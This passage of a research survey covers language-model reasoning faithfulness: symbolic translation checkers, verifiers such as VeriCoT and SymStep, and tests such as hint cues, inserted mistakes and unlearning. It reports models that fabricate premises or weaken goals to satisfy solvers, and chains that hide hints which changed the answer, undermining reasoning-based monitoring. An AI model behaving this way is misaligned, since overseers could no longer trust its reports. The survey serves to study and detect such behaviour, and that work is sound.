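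PlanBench's English descriptions come from existing PDDL files, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each new specification with the original. They checked that the goals were equivalent, the objects had the right types, and the actions had the same conditions and effects. In the table, drift is the share of solved specifications that failed this check.

| Method | Solved (%) | Solved and faithful (%) | Drift (%) |
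|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P (prompting only) | 35.5 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Training on solver success | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Training on solver success alone solved more problems than prompting but produced fewer faithful specifications. The comparison isn't quite fair, because LLM+P used GPT-4o while Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but a drift of 35.7 percent is large on its own. The most common error in the unfaithful specifications was a weakened goal, at 38.4 percent.

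In the full method, one model writes the specification, repairs it after a failure, and acts as a Judge that predicts whether the solver will accept it. Drift fell to 6.4 percent, and most of what remained involved subtler errors in the descriptions of actions. It isn't obvious why the Judge helps so much, since it learns only from the solver's verdicts and is never given a correct specification. Zhang and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the original PDDL files to compare with, and a logic puzzle that someone wrote in English has no such original.

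### Translation without a compiler

A model using SymbCoT or a similar method can make every error in Kim and colleagues' table, even though these methods have no compiler or planner. SymbCoT's only protection is the Verifier's check of the translation. Kim and colleagues used a different and much newer model to check translations, and it still missed Cases 177 and 41. There is little reason to expect GPT-4 to do better when checking its own work.

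Gaming in Kim and colleagues' sense does not apply to SymbCoT, because it requires a proof checker that the model can try to satisfy. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts, but SymbCoT gives the model no signal that a proof has failed. We therefore can't use the 107 fabrications to estimate how often symbolic chains contain invented premises.

The lack of a compiler also makes gaps harder to find. Lean will not accept a proof with a missing premise, so a model has to write the premise down somewhere for the proof to compile, as GPT-5 did. In a symbolic chain, the model can write the next line without stating the premise. The only sign of the missing fact about Harry was a step that didn't follow from the formulas, not a false or fabricated axiom. An ordinary program could compare the Translator's formulas with the facts the Solver later uses and list any additions. It might have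 flagged the remark that *Walden* is a book, but it would not have found Person(harry), because the model never wrote it.

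## Are the written steps logically valid?

A model can translate a puzzle into formulas correctly and still make an invalid inference in the next line. Checking whether a line follows from earlier ones should be easier than checking whether a formula matches an English sentence, because it requires only logic. But most chains contain some English, so a checker has to work out what each line claims before testing it.

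### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He avoided this problem in 2022 by using a small grammar to generate every sentence in PrOntoQA from a formula. Models that receive a few examples imitate these sentences in their chains. A program can then use the grammar to parse each line back into a formula and test whether it follows from the earlier lines.

In one puzzle, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and every carnivore is a mammal. Further rules lead from mammals to vertebrates, animals and multicellular things. The model must judge the statement "Fae is not herbivorous". Once it has written "Fae is a carnivore", one more step gives the answer. But it could also write "Fae is a mammal", which is just as valid, and continue to vertebrate, animal and multicellular without reaching a rule about herbivores. Saparov and He call such a step *misleading*,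 and they recorded whether a step was misleading separately from whether it was valid.

The tested models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, were good at writing valid steps, even about invented categories, but they were weaker at planning. When several valid steps were available, they sometimes chose a misleading one and often never completed the proof. This happened much less when the categories matched the real world, so the models were probably relying partly on their knowledge of animals to choose steps. The pattern persisted when several chains were sampled and put to a vote, and when the examples in the prompt demonstrated a systematic search.

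Both models are now very old. The newer models that Wang and colleagues examined made many bad inferences, but on much longer problems that required more kinds of rules. PrOntoQA requires only modus ponens, which is about the easiest rule to apply correctly.

Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if it contained a path of acceptable steps from the premises to the conclusion, and they ignored invalid steps off that path. When they allowed the model to skip intermediate lines, the share of correct proofs in each experiment was close to the share of right answers. When they required every step to apply a single rule, the two shares no longer matched well. They concluded that accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. This may be true of PrOntoQA, which includes distracting sentences to make guessing harder, but the result is about whole experiments and can't be used to judge whether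 a particular right answer has a sound chain.

Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction when they concede that SymbCoT doesn't improve planning. Poor planning can also cause an invalid step if the puzzle allows the answer Unknown, as in the worked example that stops and answers Unknown before finding the proof that Anne is white.

### Reading chains by hand

FOLIO's stories don't come from a grammar, so no program can parse chains about them as reliably. Xu and colleagues graded SymbCoT's FOLIO solutions by hand, with and without the Verifier. They used the categories described earlier, in which only right answers can be faithful or unfaithful and every wrong answer is "false". Comparing the two versions is a sensible way to test whether the Verifier improves the reasoning or only the answers.

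However, the "false" category includes both chains that reason validly from a mistranslated premise and chains that misuse modus tollens. The share of unfaithful solutions therefore doesn't measure how many solutions contain invalid steps. It could be low because most solutions with invalid steps reached wrong answers and were counted as "false" instead.

In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) graded only chains of thought that ended in the right answer. They were testing ARGOS, a method that alternates between a solver and a language model. The solver first tries to prove or refute the statement. If it can't do either, the model writes five chains of thought, and ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the model's confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the model proposes a commonsense rule that the text leaves out,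 such as "white fur reflects sunlight". ARGOS adds it to the premises, and the solver tries again.

The grading used Llama 8B, a small open model, on a version of FOLIO with some common knowledge removed and only True or False as answers. Among chains that reached the right answer, 72 percent of the ordinary ones were sound, compared with 85 percent of those from ARGOS.

With these figures, we can estimate the share of sound chains, which we could not do from accuracy alone. Llama 8B answered 68 percent of the questions correctly with ordinary chains. If 72 percent of those answers had sound chains, then about 49 percent of all its chains were sound, and 19 percent reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Assuming that sound chains always end in the right answer, the remaining 51 percent of chains were flawed, and about 37 percent of the flawed chains still reached the right answer.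 With ARGOS, accuracy was 81 percent, so about 69 percent of all answers were right with sound reasoning, and 12 percent were right despite bad reasoning.

These estimates are rough, because Cotnareanu and colleagues don't report how many chains they read. The comparison also favours ARGOS in two ways. First, it received the premises as formulas, after the researchers had filtered out failed translations. Second, when the solver produced the answer, the graders only had to check the rules the model had added, since the solver's deduction was bound to be valid. They found no bad rules in these cases. When ARGOS relied on the vote, the graders read one of the chains from the final round.

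### Asking Z3 about each step

Reading chains by hand is slow. *VeriCoT* automates it by having a language model translate each step into a formula and giving the formula to Z3. Let K be the statements accepted so far and F the new step. Two checks are enough to classify F:

- If K and ¬F cannot all be true, K *entails* F. The step is valid.
- If K and F cannot all be true, K *contradicts* F, and the step fails.
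- If both combinations are possible, F is merely *consistent* with K. It might be true, but it doesn't follow.

When a step is merely consistent, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, any accompanying document, or common sense. It translates the candidates into formulas, and Z3 removes those that contradict K. If K and the remaining candidates together entail F, the step passes, and VeriCoT adds the new premises to a human-readable list. If not, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

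The paper's main example is a question about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document states that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. Here are the chain and its check, shortened to three steps.

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." This becomes birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie). K is empty, so it cannot entail this. The model finds the same information in the question and adds it as a premise, and the step passes.
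2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. K contains a birth year but nothing about ages, so the step is merely consistent. The model supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year: ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)). Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.
3. "Charlie qualifies for benefits." This becomes Qualifies(charlie), which is again merely consistent. The model finds the rule in the document and translates it as ∀x (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)). Charlie is at most 18 and lives with Bob, so the conclusion follows.

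*VeriCoT* also claims that the check would have found a contradiction if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", but Z3 would find that step consistent with the premises, though not entailed by them. The added premise gives only an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. A contradiction would require a lower limit as well, such as the fact that someone born in 2005 turns at least 17 during 2022. VeriCoT should still reject the step as ungrounded, unless the model invents a premise to support it.

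The main weakness of searching for premises is that any consistent step will pass if the model adds the step itself as a premise. Adding Charlie's birth year was legitimate because the question states it, but the logic would be the same if the model had made the year up. VeriCoT can use another language model to judge whether the premises are acceptable. This judge accepted 84 percent of the common-sense premises for questions about tax law and at least 90 percent on the other two test sets.

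### What a passing grade is worth

The experiments used chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test set | Chains that pass (%) | Right answers among those (%) | Right answers overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

*VeriCoT* calls the middle column *precision*, meaning the share of passing chains that have the right answer. It doesn't measure how often VeriCoT judges a step correctly, which would require people to label the steps. On ProofWriter, passing is a good sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ, passing adds little evidence, since only about 86 chains passed and their accuracy was three points above the average.

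A failed check is harder to interpret. On ProofWriter, 44 percent of the right answers had chains that failed. Some of these chains were probably unsound, while others contained a mistake that didn't matter. In one, the model had to decide whether a mouse visits a rabbit. It correctly reasoned that the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so the mouse visits the rabbit. But it also said that nothing else in the puzzle eats anything, which is false because the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT failed the chain for this mistake. By Saparov and He's definition, the proof would be correct, because the path to the conclusion doesn't use the false statement.

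The better standard depends on what we want to know. The remark about eating is irrelevant to whether the answer is justified, but it is an error that matters if someone may rely on other lines of the chain.

VeriCoT can also send the problems it finds back to the model and ask for a new chain. This raised the share of passing chains on ProofWriter from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by about one point. A new chain can pass just because the model removed the text that failed. In one tax question, VeriCoT couldn't translate the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because it states a possibility rather than a fact. The chain passed after the model deleted the remark. The deletion was fine here, but in law or medicine such a caveat could be the most important part of the chain.

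### Support, relevance and contradiction

Pramanik and colleagues define validity differently in NSF-CoT. They also turn the facts in a question and the steps of a chain into simple logical statements, and check them with a solver and a language model. But they first estimate which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step, by changing facts and observing the effect. A step is *grounded* if the full context supports it, and *valid* if the facts the model relied on support it. It has *utility* if it helps to reach the answer, which is close to what Saparov and He meant by a step that isn't misleading.

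Suppose that, in the hawk puzzle, the model writes that c does not land. This follows from the premises that c is a hawk and that hawks never land. If the model would have written the same line without the second premise, it didn't rely on that premise. The step would then be grounded but not valid in Pramanik and colleagues' sense, although it is valid in the ordinary logical sense. Their measure combines whether a step follows logically with what caused the model to write it. They report that, on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, NSF-CoT outperformed methods that only alter the chain or observe the model's behaviour.

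*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks for contradictions while the model is still reasoning. The model solves puzzles such as working out which of three people has which pet and which colour of house. It makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program called a constraint propagator keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. If Alice has the cat, the program removes the cat from everyone else's options, and if that leaves somebody with only one option, it fills that in. When a claim conflicts with the table, the program rejects it and reports the conflict to the model.

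This keeps contradictory claims out of the list of accepted facts, but it doesn't make the accepted claims valid. In a sample run, the model first establishes that Bob's house is blue, which leaves red and green for Alice and Carol. It then writes that Carol's is green, and the program reports the claim as verified. The program would have reported the same for red, which is wrong. The table contains only the model's earlier claims and their consequences, not the clues, so the program can't distinguish a guess from a deduction until the guess causes a conflict. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program guarantees consistency but not entailment.

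In their experiments, contradictions were a minor problem. They gave six puzzles to Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, and ran each version three times. When the program only reported contradictions, the model solved the puzzle in 72 percent of runs. When the program only gave hints about which unknown to work on next, the model solved the puzzle in every run and never contradicted itself. Without hints, it failed because it kept repeating steps without making progress. Six puzzles are very few, but Saparov and He found the same weakness in GPT-3, which could take correct steps but had trouble choosing them.

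### When a model checks its own steps

SymbCoT's Verifier has no program behind it, only the same model with a new prompt, and its effect on accuracy was uneven.

Usmanova and colleagues tested a simpler form of self-checking called Self-Refine, in which the model answers, compares its answer with every clue, and revises it. The model solved five of 14 puzzles this way, compared with two when it answered directly and 12 when it used SymStep without hints. It solved four of the five hard puzzles but none of the four easy ones, including two that it had solved when answering directly. They attribute the failures on the easier puzzles to the model justifying its wrong answers instead of finding the errors.

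These baselines may be too low, however. With an ordinary chain of thought, Haiku got 13 of 15 AR-LSAT questions right but solved none of the 14 puzzles, not even those with three people and four clues. Errors in extracting the final answers may be part of the reason, since Usmanova and colleagues found that the extraction program misread the wordier replies of a larger model, Claude Sonnet.

A better comparison comes from Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, because they had human labels for whether the reasoning was logically correct. They used REVEAL, a collection of chains that language models wrote for ordinary questions, and took 120 chains from each of two parts of it. In the direct condition, a model read the reasoning and judged it. With FoVer, the model translated the whole argument into a Python function, including any common knowledge the argument needed, and Z3 determined whether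 the conclusion followed. These are the shares of correct judgements:

| Source of the questions | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, FoVer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |

The solver helped a great deal on MuSiQue, whose questions ask for specific facts in clear language. When the models judged directly, they often rejected valid reasoning, sometimes because they confused whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true. A solver can't make this mistake because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

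StrategyQA's questions are vaguer, and many of the translations failed to run. Pei and colleagues counted every failure as a wrong judgement. When the functions did run, about 83 percent of the judgements were correct with either model, which is better than judging directly. The functions that ran may have come from easier cases, though, so this doesn't show that FoVer would do as well on the rest.

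The models in this test judged chains that other models had written. A model that judges its own chain may also repeat its original mistake. Using an outside solver for the deduction avoids this problem there, and Canoğlu and Qara's results with Prover9 suggest that a solver is useful even with recent models.

### The checker has to translate too

A solver can only check formulas, so VeriCoT, FoVer and NSF-CoT need a language model or similar process to translate the English into formulas. The translation problem from the previous section therefore applies to every line of the chain as well as to the premises.

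A translation error can hide the kind of mistake that the checker should find. In the earlier example, a model applied the rule "If someone is quiet then they are nice" backwards and inferred that Erin is quiet because Erin is nice. Suppose the checker's translator makes the same mistake and writes Nice(x) → Quiet(x). Z3 will correctly report that the formulas entail Quiet(erin), and the invalid step will pass. A valid step can also fail if the translator writes "nice" as Nice in one line and Kind in another, because Z3 will find no connection between them. *VeriCoT* therefore limits its guarantee to the formulas and doesn't extend it to the English chain or the premises.

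PrOntoQA avoids the problem because its grammar gives each sentence a single formula. SymStep's fixed format does something similar for the model's claims, but the model still has to read the clues, and the program can't check whether the model has read them correctly.

A symbolic chain of thought is easier to check this way because steps written as formulas don't need a translator. If a model using SymbCoT writes Yellow(ben) → Simpsons(ben), a program can pass it to Z3 after minor changes to the notation. The premises would still need translating, and so would some steps, because SymbCoT's chains mix formulas with English explanations.

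*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to check translations without a language model. According to the paper, most existing methods for judging a formula against its sentence depend on a model's opinion or on rough measures of similarity. FOL-Proof instead uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the readings that a sentence allows, and a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if ¬(φ ↔ ψ) cannot be true in any situation, which a solver can check. This would catch the reversed rule about Erin, but it would not supply a fact that the text leaves unsaid, such as that Harry, who read *Walden*, is a person. Also, if a sentence has two possible readings, matching one doesn't show that the writer meant it.

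## How can one test whether an answer depends on the chain?

A chain's text can't show whether it produced the answer, so an experimenter has to change something, such as the chain, the question or the model, and see what happens to the answer.

### Cutting the chain short

The simplest test is to stop the model partway through its chain and ask for its answer, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call *early answering*. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked for an answer each time, and recorded how often it matched the answer from the full chain.

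In this invented example, two models each write 100 chains of four sentences. The table shows how many answers at each point match the chain's final answer.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Model B | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

Model A usually needs most of its chain to reach its final answer, while Model B nearly always gives the same answer with none of its chain as with all of it. Lanham and colleagues summarize such results by plotting the share of answers that match the full-chain answer against the share of the chain kept, then measuring the area between the curve and the 100 percent line. If we join the points with straight lines, this area is 0.34 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B.

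In the real experiment, the score was 0.44 on algebra problems, 0.26 on logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, and 0.02 on easy science questions. On the logic questions, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, so newly wrong answers must have nearly cancelled out the corrected ones. The change in accuracy can therefore understate how much a chain affects a model's answers.

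Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the test to single chains by tracking the probability of the final answer. For example, if a model asked for 5! doesn't answer 120 after writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, but does after a second line that works out the product, the second line probably helped.

A high score can be misleading because the end of a chain usually states the answer. Removing that statement may change the model's reply even if the model was only copying it and the earlier sentences had no influence.

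A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that can solve a problem without a chain needs it less but may still use it. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without a chain mostly when their initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful chains were more likely when it was weak. Agreement between the two answers is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness.

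Lanham and colleagues also ran a larger version of Wei and colleagues' test in which dots replace the chain, and again the dots did not improve accuracy. When they had a model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit of a chain doesn't seem to come from information hidden in its wording.

### Inserting a mistake

If a model relies on its chain, a mistake in the chain should affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues had a second model add a mistake to one sentence of the chain, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the second model changed the 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67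 percent instead of its original answer.

The scores were 0.52 on algebra, 0.31 on logic and 0.07 on easy science, the same order as for early answering. An unchanged answer has several possible explanations. The inserted sentence may not be wrong, since Lanham and colleagues found plausible mistakes in only about 80 percent of cases. The mistake may be irrelevant to the answer. Or the model may correct the mistake, which is good reasoning and requires using the chain.

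*RFEval* tries to separate open corrections from silent ones. OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. *RFEval* put this argument at the start of a reasoning model's thinking and let the model continue. It counted only cases where the argument supported a different answer from the one the model had given before.

To count as faithful, the model must not reason towards one answer and then give another without explanation, either before or after the insertion. It may abandon the flawed argument if it identifies the flaw. The insertion must also change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

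Twelve open models failed this test in 49.7 percent of cases, mostly because their output became inconsistent after the insertion. The average pass rate was 58.3 percent on logic questions, some of them from PrOntoQA, but 28.1 percent on mathematics and 24.2 percent on programming. On logic, Qwen3-32B passed 88.6 percent of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 8.6 percent. Across models and tasks, the pass rate was almost unrelated to accuracy.

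The scoring still penalizes some good reasoning. If a model points out the flaw in a bad argument and returns to its original answer, its output is consistent, but the published formula counts it as unfaithful because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, whereas a model that accepts the argument and gets the problem wrong counts as faithful. *RFEval* attributes the low scores on mathematics and programming to silent corrections, but open corrections would also lower them.

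The test also requires editing the model's thinking, which companies often don't let outsiders do. When the experimenters put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, commercial models often treated it as the user's writing.

### Planting a cue in the question

The hint tests behind Barez and colleagues' argument change the question without editing the chain. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using cues such as an answer attributed to an expert.

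Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young then used two methods to check whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The first counted a chain as acknowledging it if the chain matched certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

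| What the hint was | Phrases and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The overall rate of acknowledgement was 82.6 percent by the first method and 69.7 percent by the second, so the result depends heavily on how the experimenter defines acknowledgement. By the second method, rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, much higher than the 39 percent in the earlier tests that Barez and colleagues cite. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference.

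Which text the reader sees also matters. In a rougher keyword search, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking but only 28.6 percent of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no readable text could record everything that influenced an answer. They ran the cue test on three small models and found that at least 80 percent of the chains didn't acknowledge the hint. When they replaced those chains with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60 percent of cases for one model and hint, so chains that left out the hint still affected the answer.

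They also analysed how much of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the chain, and found that a chain could transmit part of this effect without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that the answer is B may lead the model to write an argument for B, which then leads it to answer B. The answer depends on the chain, even though the chain omits the reason the model argued for B.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and found that, with one model and the professor hint, at least one of 16 chains acknowledged the hint close to 90 percent of the time. They take this as a sign of incompleteness. But if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 chains would include at least one acknowledgement 89 percent of the time, and someone who read a single chain would usually see no acknowledgement of the hint.

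The cue test therefore measures whether a chain discloses a known influence. That matters to anyone monitoring a model, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the chain.

### Asking the question both ways

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar behaviour on ordinary questions. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", chosen so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction.

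In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered No. Given the reverse question, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and answered No again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

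Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one question than on the other, and its errors matched a general leaning towards Yes or No on similar questions. Unfaithful pairs made up 13.49 percent of the total for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

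One objection is that changing the wording might lead a model to recall different facts and then reason faithfully from them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that some models kept the same facts and changed only the argument, as in the example about the river. For the median model, this happened in 18 percent of unfaithful pairs. They could also partly detect the leaning in the model's activations before it began to reason. But in another 52 percent of pairs, only the facts differed. These cases are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a false fact in the chain, such as a film's release date, may well have produced the wrong answer.

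The low rates for reasoning models don't show that their answers depend on their chains either. A model that can identify the older film will answer both questions correctly and pass the test, even if its chain has no effect on its answers.

DeepSeek-R1's measured rate of unfaithfulness depends heavily on the test. The model contradicted itself on 0.37 percent of all question pairs. Among answers that a hint had changed, it failed to acknowledge the hint in about 25 percent of Young's cases and 61 percent of the earlier ones.

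Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for invalid steps in solutions with correct final answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one example with n = 2, then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. In a separate conversation, the same model identified this step as invalid. This suggests that the answer had some other basis, but the model could also have made a bad inference and relied on it.

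### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a chain doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If we remove the line saying that penguins are birds, the model can still supply that fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore change the weights themselves in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

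Their method has four stages:

1. The model answers a question directly, and also writes a chain of thought for it.
2. Software splits the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, the experimenters train a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely.
4. Each copy answers the question without writing a chain.

If any copy gives a different answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. To compare individual steps, Tutek and colleagues measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. They also check that the training hasn't damaged the model more generally. On a sample of other questions, the copies usually gave the same answers as before at least about 95 percent of the time, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

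An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain is unfaithful. The training may have failed to remove the information, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound. They also found that people didn't consider the steps with the greatest effect especially plausible as explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations would lead us to expect.

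Tutek and colleagues argue, following Parcalabescu and Frank, that cutting or editing a chain measures only *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's answer agrees with the text before it. This is a strong objection to using such edits to test whether the chain describes the model's hidden reasoning, but editing the chain is the right way to test whether the answer depends on the written chain. If the model can replace a deleted fact from memory, its answer didn't depend on that fact being written down.

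Unlearning, by contrast, is a weak test of whether the written text matters, because the altered model answers without a chain. A positive result means the model uses information similar to the chain's when it answers directly. The method also seems better suited to general knowledge than to logic puzzles. In the hawk puzzle, the premise that hawks never land is given in the prompt and is false in reality, so the weights may contain no such fact to remove.

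### Measuring the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes measurements that don't require a new hint or mistake for every task. If x is the input, T the chain and A the answer, a faithful chain should have three properties:

- **Sufficiency**: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | T) is low.
- **Completeness**, which the formulas about Harry and *Walden* lacked: the conditional mutual information I(x; A | T), or what the input adds once we know the chain, is close to zero.
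- **Necessity**: changing the chain changes the answer.

Experimenters measure sufficiency by giving the chain to a different language model and calculating how uncertain that model is about the answer. They can test completeness and necessity by blocking parts of the original model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text. Blocking the answer's access to the input gives P(A | T), and blocking its access to the chain gives P(A | x). They compare each with the unblocked distribution, P(A | x, T), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A small divergence after blocking the input indicates completeness, and a large divergence after blocking the chain indicates necessity.

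The hawk puzzle shows why we need more than one measurement. In it, a model writes a valid proof that the statement is false, but it answers False because it reacts to the word "never". The chain is sufficient because the proof ends with the answer. The chain also appears complete, because the model can still copy the answer from the proof if we block the input. Only blocking the chain would reveal the shortcut, because the answer would stay the same.

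A second set of measurements uses gradients, which estimate how much the answer would change if each token's representation changed slightly. The experimenters add up the gradients for the input and for the chain, then calculate each one's share of the total. A larger share for the chain suggests that the answer depends on it more. However, the chain's length may also affect its share, because a longer chain has more tokens to add up.

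To validate these measurements, the experimenters compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time, and the other model did so 54.3 percent of the time. The entropy and gradient measurements also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measurement that blocks the chain ranked it as less faithful. This is a weak test, because a measurement unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. It also treats the cue test as the standard, despite Zaman and Srivastava's objections.

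A training experiment gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. Researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct three quarters of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. The researchers changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the chain, and compared the effects. As training went on, the answer came to depend more on the value in the prompt than on the one in the chain.

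### Do the tests agree with human judgement?

For their benchmark, FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains with the labels from their two annotators. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful according to the labels with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. A perfect score is 100. These are some of the results on logic questions, by the model that wrote the chains:

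| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 37.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| Early answering | 48.6 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Inserting mistakes | 47.9 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 47.9 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| A language model judging the whole chain | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |

The edits did only a little better than guessing, and paraphrasing Qwen's chains did worse. A language model that only read the chain matched the annotators' labels much more closely. This is unsurprising, because the annotators had also relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps. They may have labeled a convincing chain faithful even though the answer didn't depend on it, and an edit that showed this would then count as wrong.

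*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CIE-Scorer, a newer detector that uses the model's internal features. It selects a few important tokens from each sentence and uses circuit tracing to identify which features contributed to them. It builds one graph from the results, with a node for each sentence, and a second from the model's representations of the sentences themselves. The more the two graphs differ, the more likely CIE-Scorer is to classify the chain as unfaithful.

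On Llama's chains, CIE-Scorer had F1 scores of 60.8 on logic, 71.5 on factual questions, 72.8 on algebra and 79.7 on biology, the highest in its paper's comparison. That comparison leaves out FaithCoT-Bench's judge of whole chains, which had scored 77.7, 69.7, 67.8 and 79.2 respectively. The test questions may not be exactly the same, but CIE-Scorer looks clearly worse on logic and only slightly better elsewhere.

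It also learns from the annotators' labels. A good score therefore shows that a model's internal activity helps to predict those labels, but it doesn't confirm that the annotators were right about how the model reached its answers.

### A chain can be used without being necessary

Suppose a model can reach the same answer to a puzzle by following its chain or by working directly from the question. If we remove only one of these routes, the other still gives that answer. Neither route is necessary, though both may have contributed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it affects every test that removes something and checks whether the answer changes.

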